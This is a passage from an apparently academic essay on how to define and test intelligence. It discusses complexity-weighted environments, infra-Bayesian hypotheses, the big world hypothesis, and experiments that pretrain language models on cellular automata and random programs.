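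The policy works for every possible table, and Kosoy argues that something like this must always be true. Kosoy assumes an environment of infinite complexity, a computable rule for calculating rewards, and a computable policy whose average shortfall approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient. If the policy succeeded only in this environment, "the environment in which this policy succeeds" would be a finite description of it, which an infinitely complex environment can't have. If the policy succeeded in finitely many environments, a few more bits could specify which one, again giving a finite description. So the policy must succeed in infinitely many environments, and Kosoy concludes that it is a learning algorithm for that class.

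This is only a sketch, and a strict version would have to distinguish definitions from programs, because a finite definition can specify a sequence that no program can compute. The conclusion also doesn't show that success requires learning. If an environment displays a patternless table but gives full reward whatever the agent does, the policy "do nothing" succeeds in it and in infinitely many others without learning anything. The theorem would need to exclude environments where the complex part doesn't affect the reward.

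Kosoy also assumes that a finite number of bits can describe all the traps. If the wrong door killed the agent at every level, a policy would need to know the whole table in advance. A finite program can contain only part of the table, so it would eventually open a fatal door. But if every fatal door had a skull painted on it, the agent could avoid them all by following a short rule. Kosoy leaves open what a good policy would look like in environments whose traps have no finite description.

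The premise that a computable policy comes close to the best possible result is strong. It fails in the half-regular environment if the odd bits come from a patternless table, because the best possible policy then gets every bit right, while no computable policy gets more than about three quarters of them right on average. Kosoy asks whether the argument could be extended to policies that can reach only part of the optimal reward.

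### Hypotheses that leave things open

An environment is *realizable* for an agent if one of the hypotheses the agent can represent describes it exactly. Many guarantees for learners assume realizability, but the assumption is usually false for an *embedded agent*, which is part of the world it is trying to understand. If the world contains more information than the agent can store, every complete hypothesis the agent can hold is wrong somewhere. Unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem. AIXI has it, but AIXI considers only computable environments, and a world that contained AIXI would not be computable.

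*Infra-Bayesian* theory, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, allows incomplete hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis gives an exact probability for every observation, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability rules and is true if the real environment is in the set. One such hypothesis is "Every even bit copies the one before it, and the odd bits can be anything." It is true of the half-regular environment whatever table supplies the odd bits, and the agent can store it in a few words.

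Sets of probabilities have an older history in philosophy and statistics. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains, Levi called a set that represents someone's beliefs a *credal set*, and Walley built a general theory of probability around such sets. The usual way to make decisions with a credal set is to find each policy's worst expected result across the probabilities in the set, then choose the policy for which that result is best.

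Suppose an agent can bet $1 on each bit of the half-regular sequence or pass. Over 1,000 rounds, it can guarantee itself $500 by betting on the even bits and passing on the odd ones. An agent that models the odd bits as coin flips has no reason to pass on them, because it expects to break even on those bets. But if it bets every round and an opponent who can predict its bets chooses the odd bits, it will lose $500 on them, which cancels the $500 it wins on the even bits.

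This theory guarantees that if at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the hypotheses form a learnable class, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least what the best policy for that hypothesis can guarantee. The agent doesn't have to know at the start which hypothesis is true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* contrasts this with smoothed online learning, a related approach in which the learner already knows the credal set.

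Regret is therefore redefined here as the shortfall from what the true hypothesis allows anyone to guarantee. In the betting game, that amount is $500, so an agent that wins $500 has no regret, even though someone who knew the table could win $1,000. A vague hypothesis sets an even lower standard. "Anything can happen" is true in every environment, but it lets the agent guarantee only what it would get by passing every time.

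A hypothesis can be useful even if it makes no predictions about most of the world. In one class of examples in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and makes a prediction only about that action. It predicts that the expected reward plus a score for the next situation will be at least a certain amount. Similarly, someone might advise a traveller to take the eight o'clock ferry because it usually arrives by noon. The advice can be reliable, and the traveller can test it, even if neither of them knows anything about the other ferries.

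Infra-Bayesian theory doesn't remove the problem of traps. It removes only the requirement that the agent be able to describe its environment completely.

### Worlds bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that the world is generally far bigger than any agent in it, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. An agent may then be unable to store the best fixed policy, even with plenty of time to learn. It should instead keep adjusting an approximate policy to the part of the world it is currently in. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem as one of memory, since a small agent has to decide what to take in and what to keep.

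Researchers often model this by giving the agent an artificial limit on memory or computing time. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. Their environments can carry out any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere.

An example is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Nine cells have 512 possible combinations of colours, so 512 bits are enough to specify the rule. People have built computers out of patterns on this grid, so in principle a pattern could also be an agent. Some of its cells would receive observations, others store its memory, and others produce its actions.

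Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, if its boundary meets certain conditions, such an agent observes only part of its environment, which has infinitely many possible states. More memory doesn't change this, because a larger agent is still a finite part of an infinite grid.

They conclude that an embedded agent should never stop learning, but this conclusion depends partly on the goal they give it. That goal is to maximise *interactivity*, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but the agent can predict it from past experience. The agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and an agent that stops learning achieves less than it could. With ordinary rewards, an agent that stops learning need not do worse. For example, in a big world where one button always gives the maximum reward, an agent can learn to press it and then stop learning.

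The Game of Life also shows that a big world can be simple. If the grid starts with a simple pattern, a program of perhaps a thousand bits describes its entire future. An agent could store this program and still be unable to track all the cells that affect it. A complexity bound therefore doesn't ensure that the world is small enough for an agent to model, so a theory that needs realizability has to assume it separately.

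### Whether these results still need simple regularities

A defender of simple environments could reply that these agents all succeed because something in their environments is simple. The half-regular sequence has a copying rule. Dong and colleagues' agent needs a small summary that captures most of what matters. Kosoy's sketch assumes that a finite program can succeed, and an infra-Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that is both true and informative. Without such regularity, the guarantees fail or become trivial.

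This is correct and follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. But a complexity bound requires the whole environment to have a short description, while these agents need only a regular connection between some of their actions and their rewards. The half-regular environment and the series of levels both have such a connection, yet every complexity bound excludes them.

A better reply for the defender is to replace the patternless table with coin flips, much as "each household gets a random number" could replace the phone book. Each policy's expected score in the new environment equals its average score over all possible tables. A theory that covers the coin-flip version therefore covers most half-regular environments, at least for agents that have no information about the table. The same replacement works for the levels with two doors. So a restriction to simple rules excludes less than it appears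 to, provided the rules may include chance.

The replacement works only if the complex part behaves like chance from the agent's point of view. In the betting game, an agent that bets on the odd bits loses $500 on them to an opponent who anticipates its bets, but breaks even on them on average if they are coin flips. A theory that replaced the opponent with coin flips would therefore give the same expected score to an agent that bets every round and an agent that passes on the odd bits. Other people are the most obvious part of the environment that responds to the agent in this way. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow for such an opponent without describing how the opponent thinks.

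The regularities don't need short descriptions, either. Suppose the even bits follow a second patternless table with a million entries instead of copying the odd bits, and the learner has this table stored. A short command retrieves it, so by Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem the learner can predict the even bits almost as well as if they followed a simple rule. Even a learner without the stored table could memorise it if the entries repeated after the millionth.

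## Whether favouring simple environments leaves out what calls for intelligence

The argument against complex environments has mostly been that agents cannot do much in them. But agents may do well in simple environments without being intelligent, and a theory based mostly on such environments would measure very little.

### When one rule is enough

The maze example comes from a project on whether anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one, with a model of the world, a way of planning and a representation of its values. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* requires a diverse class of environments because something with none of these parts could succeed in a narrow class. For example, the rule "stay against the left wall" works in mazes without loops.

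These mazes don't have to be simple. Suppose a builder takes a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 closed cells and opens either the north or the west wall of each cell. Cells on the north edge open to the west, cells on the west edge open to the north, and the north-west corner cell opens neither. For every other cell, the builder tosses a coin to decide. The maze never contains a loop, because the most south-easterly cell of a loop would need both openings. The builder tosses the coin 998,001 times, so almost every such maze takes about a million bits to describe. The left-wall rule still gets through any of them in about two million steps at most, because it uses each passage at most once in each direction.

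So the rule works because all the mazes lack loops, not because they have short descriptions. If some mazes had loops, a policy that followed a wall could circle a detached block forever. The rule's success also depends on the scoring, which counts any policy that ever reaches the exit. If agents ran the same maze repeatedly and lost points for every step, a policy that remembered the dead ends would beat the left-wall rule.

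Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single deterministic environment can test intelligence, however complex it is. For any agent, there is another that earns the same reward in that environment while ignoring everything it observes, because it just replays the first agent's actions. If a grandmaster beats a chess program that always answers the same moves in the same way, a recording of the grandmaster's moves will beat it too. The recording fails only when the environments vary and call for different actions.

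### Variety and reliable signs

In 1996, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a related thesis, that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with environmental complexity. By complexity he meant the number of different conditions an organism may face, rather than the length of a description. The thesis doesn't imply that every complex environment produces thinking creatures.

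Godfrey-Smith added that cognition is useful when conditions that matter to an organism vary, but only if the organism can perceive reliable signs of those conditions. Suppose food is in the trees on 70% of days and on the ground on the rest. An animal that always searches the trees eats on 70% of days. One that follows its nose eats on 80% of days if the smell points to the right place 80% of the time, but on only 60% if the smell is right 60% of the time. Even with the better nose, it would do worse than the animal that always searches the trees if its extra brain tissue used up the equivalent of 15 days' food in every hundred.

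One objection is that organisms partly construct their environments, as the biologist Richard Lewontin stressed. An animal might deal with a variable climate by digging a burrow instead of by thinking. Much of the complexity that social animals face also comes from other clever animals, so cognition helps to create the complexity that is supposed to explain it.

Intelligence is useful when the best action varies and the agent can find out which action is best. A patternless table has plenty of variety, but no reliable signs of which action is best. A million-bit maze has both variety and reliable signs, but an agent that follows the left-hand wall doesn't need to know which maze it is in.

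### How much complex environments weigh

Alexander also objects that the universal intelligence measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He writes, without giving a proof, that almost all environments have a K above 100, but those with a K of at most 100 almost completely determine an agent's score.

The first half of the charge is right, since fewer than 2^101 environments have a complexity of at most 100 bits and infinitely many have more. The second half depends on how much all the others weigh together. Each environment's weight halves with every extra bit, but the number of environments nearly doubles. By a standard theorem of algorithmic information theory, the number of objects with complexity at most n is about

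2^(n − K(n)),

up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. K(n) is the complexity of the number n itself. It appears because no valid program is the beginning of another, so a program has to indicate where it ends. This uses up about K(n) of its n bits and leaves the rest free. Each environment with a complexity of about n has a weight of about 2^(−n), so together they weigh about 2^(−K(n)).

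This total falls very slowly, because large numbers can have short descriptions. We can estimate it roughly by replacing K(n) with the length of n in the Elias delta code, a standard code for whole numbers. Environments above 100 bits then have 14% of the total weight, those above 1,000 bits have 10%, and those above a million bits have 5%.

These percentages are only illustrations, because the constant factor can change them a great deal. On Hibbard's rigged machine, a one-bit program can determine nearly the whole score. On a machine that runs programs only after a 101-bit password, every environment has a complexity of more than 100 bits, so environments that complex determine the whole score. Alexander's claim is therefore true on some machines and false on others.

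For any given margin, there is still some k such that environments with complexity above k cannot together change a score by more than that margin. But k may be enormous, and no program can calculate a high enough k for every margin. If a program could, the number just above its answer could be described briefly by giving the program and the margin. Environments of about that complexity would then have a large combined weight, which would exceed the margin if the margin were small enough, so the program's answer would be too low.

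A map of a building with 1,024 rooms takes about 20,000 bits, so any particular building has negligible weight. But there are about 2^20,000 possible maps, and together the buildings have about as much weight as one environment whose program contains everything except the map. An agent that learns by exploring a building and remembering the way therefore gets credit for this ability. However, a complexity bound of 10,000 bits would exclude nearly all the buildings.

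Complexity weighting is therefore much less restrictive than a low complexity bound. It includes large families of complex environments if a short program can describe the family, and these are often the environments where an agent has something to learn. It gives little weight to a particular complex environment, such as the town with one specific phone book. An agent that happens to know that phone book gets almost no credit for it, as Legg and Hutter intended for specialists.

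### Making complexity count for more

Hibbard suggests that longer programs should perhaps weigh more than short ones in an intelligence test. Occam's razor favours short programs when a learner is looking for one that explains its data, because the program is then an answer. In a test the programs are questions, and he argues that longer ones are harder. He acknowledges that short programs are more likely to arise by chance, which is a reason to favour them, since an examiner may want to weight environments by how likely they are.

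An examiner can keep giving larger environments more weight only if there are finitely many of them, and Hibbard's limits on size ensure this. He also gives agents more time in larger environments. If all environments shared one schedule, a lucky early move in a simple environment could count for more than good decisions in a difficult one, because agents take longer to learn the difficult one.

Hibbard's minimum size excludes tiny programs, but it doesn't ensure that an environment calls for intelligence. An environment that displays a patternless table and gives full reward for every action is complex but trivial. A high minimum would also exclude chess against a short program, because the rules and the opponent together have a fairly short description. Hernández-Orallo avoids both mistakes by judging difficulty from the policies that succeed.

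Another solution is to let the agent's results determine which environments it faces. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, design a test that adjusts to the agent's level, as some computerised exams do. They give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did, and present the adjustment as a way to avoid choosing between simple and complex environments. They also require that different agents can score differently in each environment, which rules out the environment that rewards every action.

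### Environments full of other agents

A simple environment can become demanding if other agents live in it. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed choosing environments from a *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) outlines how it works. The examiner randomly chooses an environment with room for several agents, favouring short programs, and fills it with agents chosen in the same way. The probability of the combination is the probability of the empty environment multiplied by the probability of each agent. The agents interact for a number of steps. Then one mechanism updates the agents, another updates the environments, and the next generation begins.

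Adding other agents without this selection isn't enough, because most randomly chosen programs wouldn't challenge the agent. In a game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins if the coins match. Many first-generation opponents will always show heads or simply alternate, and any agent that notices simple patterns will beat them. If losing opponents tend to disappear, later generations will consist of players that are harder to predict or that notice patterns in the agent's own play. Doing well then takes more skill, even though the game's rules are no longer than before.

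Selection can also go too far, because it rewards opponents for being hard to beat, and such opponents don't always make intelligence useful. An opponent that chooses at random wins half its games on average against anyone. If only such opponents were left, all agents would get the same expected score, and the game would no longer measure anything. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* accepts that using the distribution "has many issues".

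### Training on cellular automata

Another version of the worry is that simple surroundings may fail to produce intelligence, and experiments with language models have tested it. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of many rules for elementary cellular automata. These automata are rows of zeros and ones in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Each copy was given stretches of 60 steps, 100 cells wide, and had to predict the row one step or five steps later.

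They then froze the inner layers of each model and trained only the input and output layers on new tasks. Two tasks were to continue a sequence of shapes on a grid. In the easy version only the colours changed, while in the hard version the shapes also moved and turned. The other tasks were to predict the moves of strong chess players and to find the best moves in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps.

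Zhang and colleagues measured complexity from the rows a rule produced, using a method that counts distinct patterns. The correlations with success were all positive:

| Task | Measure of success | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy shapes | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Nim | Speed in reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Hard shapes | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |

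A correlation of 0.73 means complexity accounts for about half of the variation between models, while 0.39 means about 15%. Models trained on rules that settle into uniform or repeating patterns generally did worst. Those trained on rules that mix order and disorder did best at chess. When the researchers shuffled the order of the rows, the models learned the easy task much more slowly, and some never reached 80%. So the models' success depended on how each row led to the next, and not only on the variety within each row.

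Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data lie at the "edge of chaos", where a system is hard to predict but not random. The evidence for an upper limit is weaker than for the general trend, and comes mainly from poor results on hard shapes and chess after training on a few chaotic rules, including 105 and 150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to predict. But under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of the three cells are 1, and rule 105 does the opposite. A model that found either rule could predict the next row perfectly, so randomness can't be the whole explanation.

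The models could predict each row by applying the rule to the current one, but they didn't always do so. Those trained on more complex output attended more to earlier rows, with a correlation of 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this roundabout solution is what helps the models on other tasks.

A related paper, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), used a much wider range of rules. Each sequence came from its own rule, a small neural network with random parameters that updates a grid of 12 by 12 cells. Memorising one rule was therefore useless, and a model had to work out the rule from each sequence. The models trained on 164 million tokens of this data, where a token is a block of four cells, before ordinary training on web text, mathematics or computer code.

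In models with 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, the preparation lowered final perplexity, a measure of their uncertainty about the next token, by about 4 to 6%. They also reached the level of unprepared models 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Preparing with ten times as much ordinary text helped less. The effect on reasoning was mostly modest. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. An improvement on programming problems was too small to rule out chance.

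Lee and colleagues found that the best level of complexity for the training sequences depended on what the model was meant for. They measured complexity by how far gzip, a standard compression program, could shrink the sequences. Models meant for web text gained most from sequences that compressed to at least half their original size, and models meant for code gained most from sequences that compressed to 30–40%. The web text itself compressed to 60–70% and the code to 32%, so the best sequences seemed to be about as complex as the material that came later.

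### Training on random programs

Other researchers have drawn their training data from random programs in general. Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), who trained a neural network on the output of random programs run with a time limit, and no real data. The network learned to approximate Solomonoff induction, updating its predictions as it read each new sequence. Cowsik and colleagues extended this work in 2026 by letting the program generator evolve alongside the learner.

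This seems to show that a network can acquire a general preference for simple explanations from the right environments. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the data can't be the only cause, because the counting argument applies even to training sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution. Since the network's design or the training method must also have contributed a bias, they recommend studying the preferences networks have before training.

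### What training can show about a definition

Every rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment takes eight bits, so the environment's Kolmogorov complexity can't explain why some models did better than others. The experiment varied the complexity of the histories that the rules produce. The results therefore don't support excluding environments with short programs, since even a very low upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity would admit all the rules that made the best training material.

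The experiments also leave open how to define intelligence. They show which data prepare a certain kind of network for certain tasks, and the researchers had to choose those tasks before they could call any model more capable. While training on the automata, the models only made predictions, which did not affect their later inputs, so the results reveal little about environments where an agent has to explore or avoid traps.

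Even if intelligence would be the best policy in an environment, a learner there may never become intelligent. According to the *easy paths hypothesis*, in many environments general intelligence greatly outperforms narrow skills and a learner can reach it through a series of small improvements. According to the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, and even where general intelligence would do best, learners usually get stuck with narrow skills because every small change makes them perform worse.

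The history of game-playing programs supports hard paths. Programs built or trained to play chess, Go and StarCraft became good at those games and nothing else, although people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Human evolution is weak evidence for easy paths, because anyone who asks the question must live where intelligence did arise, however unlikely that was. A better test would be to give many animal species brains with as many neurons as ours, without adding weight or using more energy, and see how many had developed science after a hundred million years. Language models are evidence for easy paths, since training them only to predict text has given them a wide range of abilities.

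Testing for intelligence doesn't require knowing which hypothesis is true, though building or explaining intelligence does. An environment can be a good test as long as intelligent agents do better in it than others, even if training in it would not make any learner intelligent. Conversely, training on a cellular automaton with a complex rule may help a network with chess, but predicting the automaton's next row is a nearly worthless test, because a program with an eight-line table gets every answer right.
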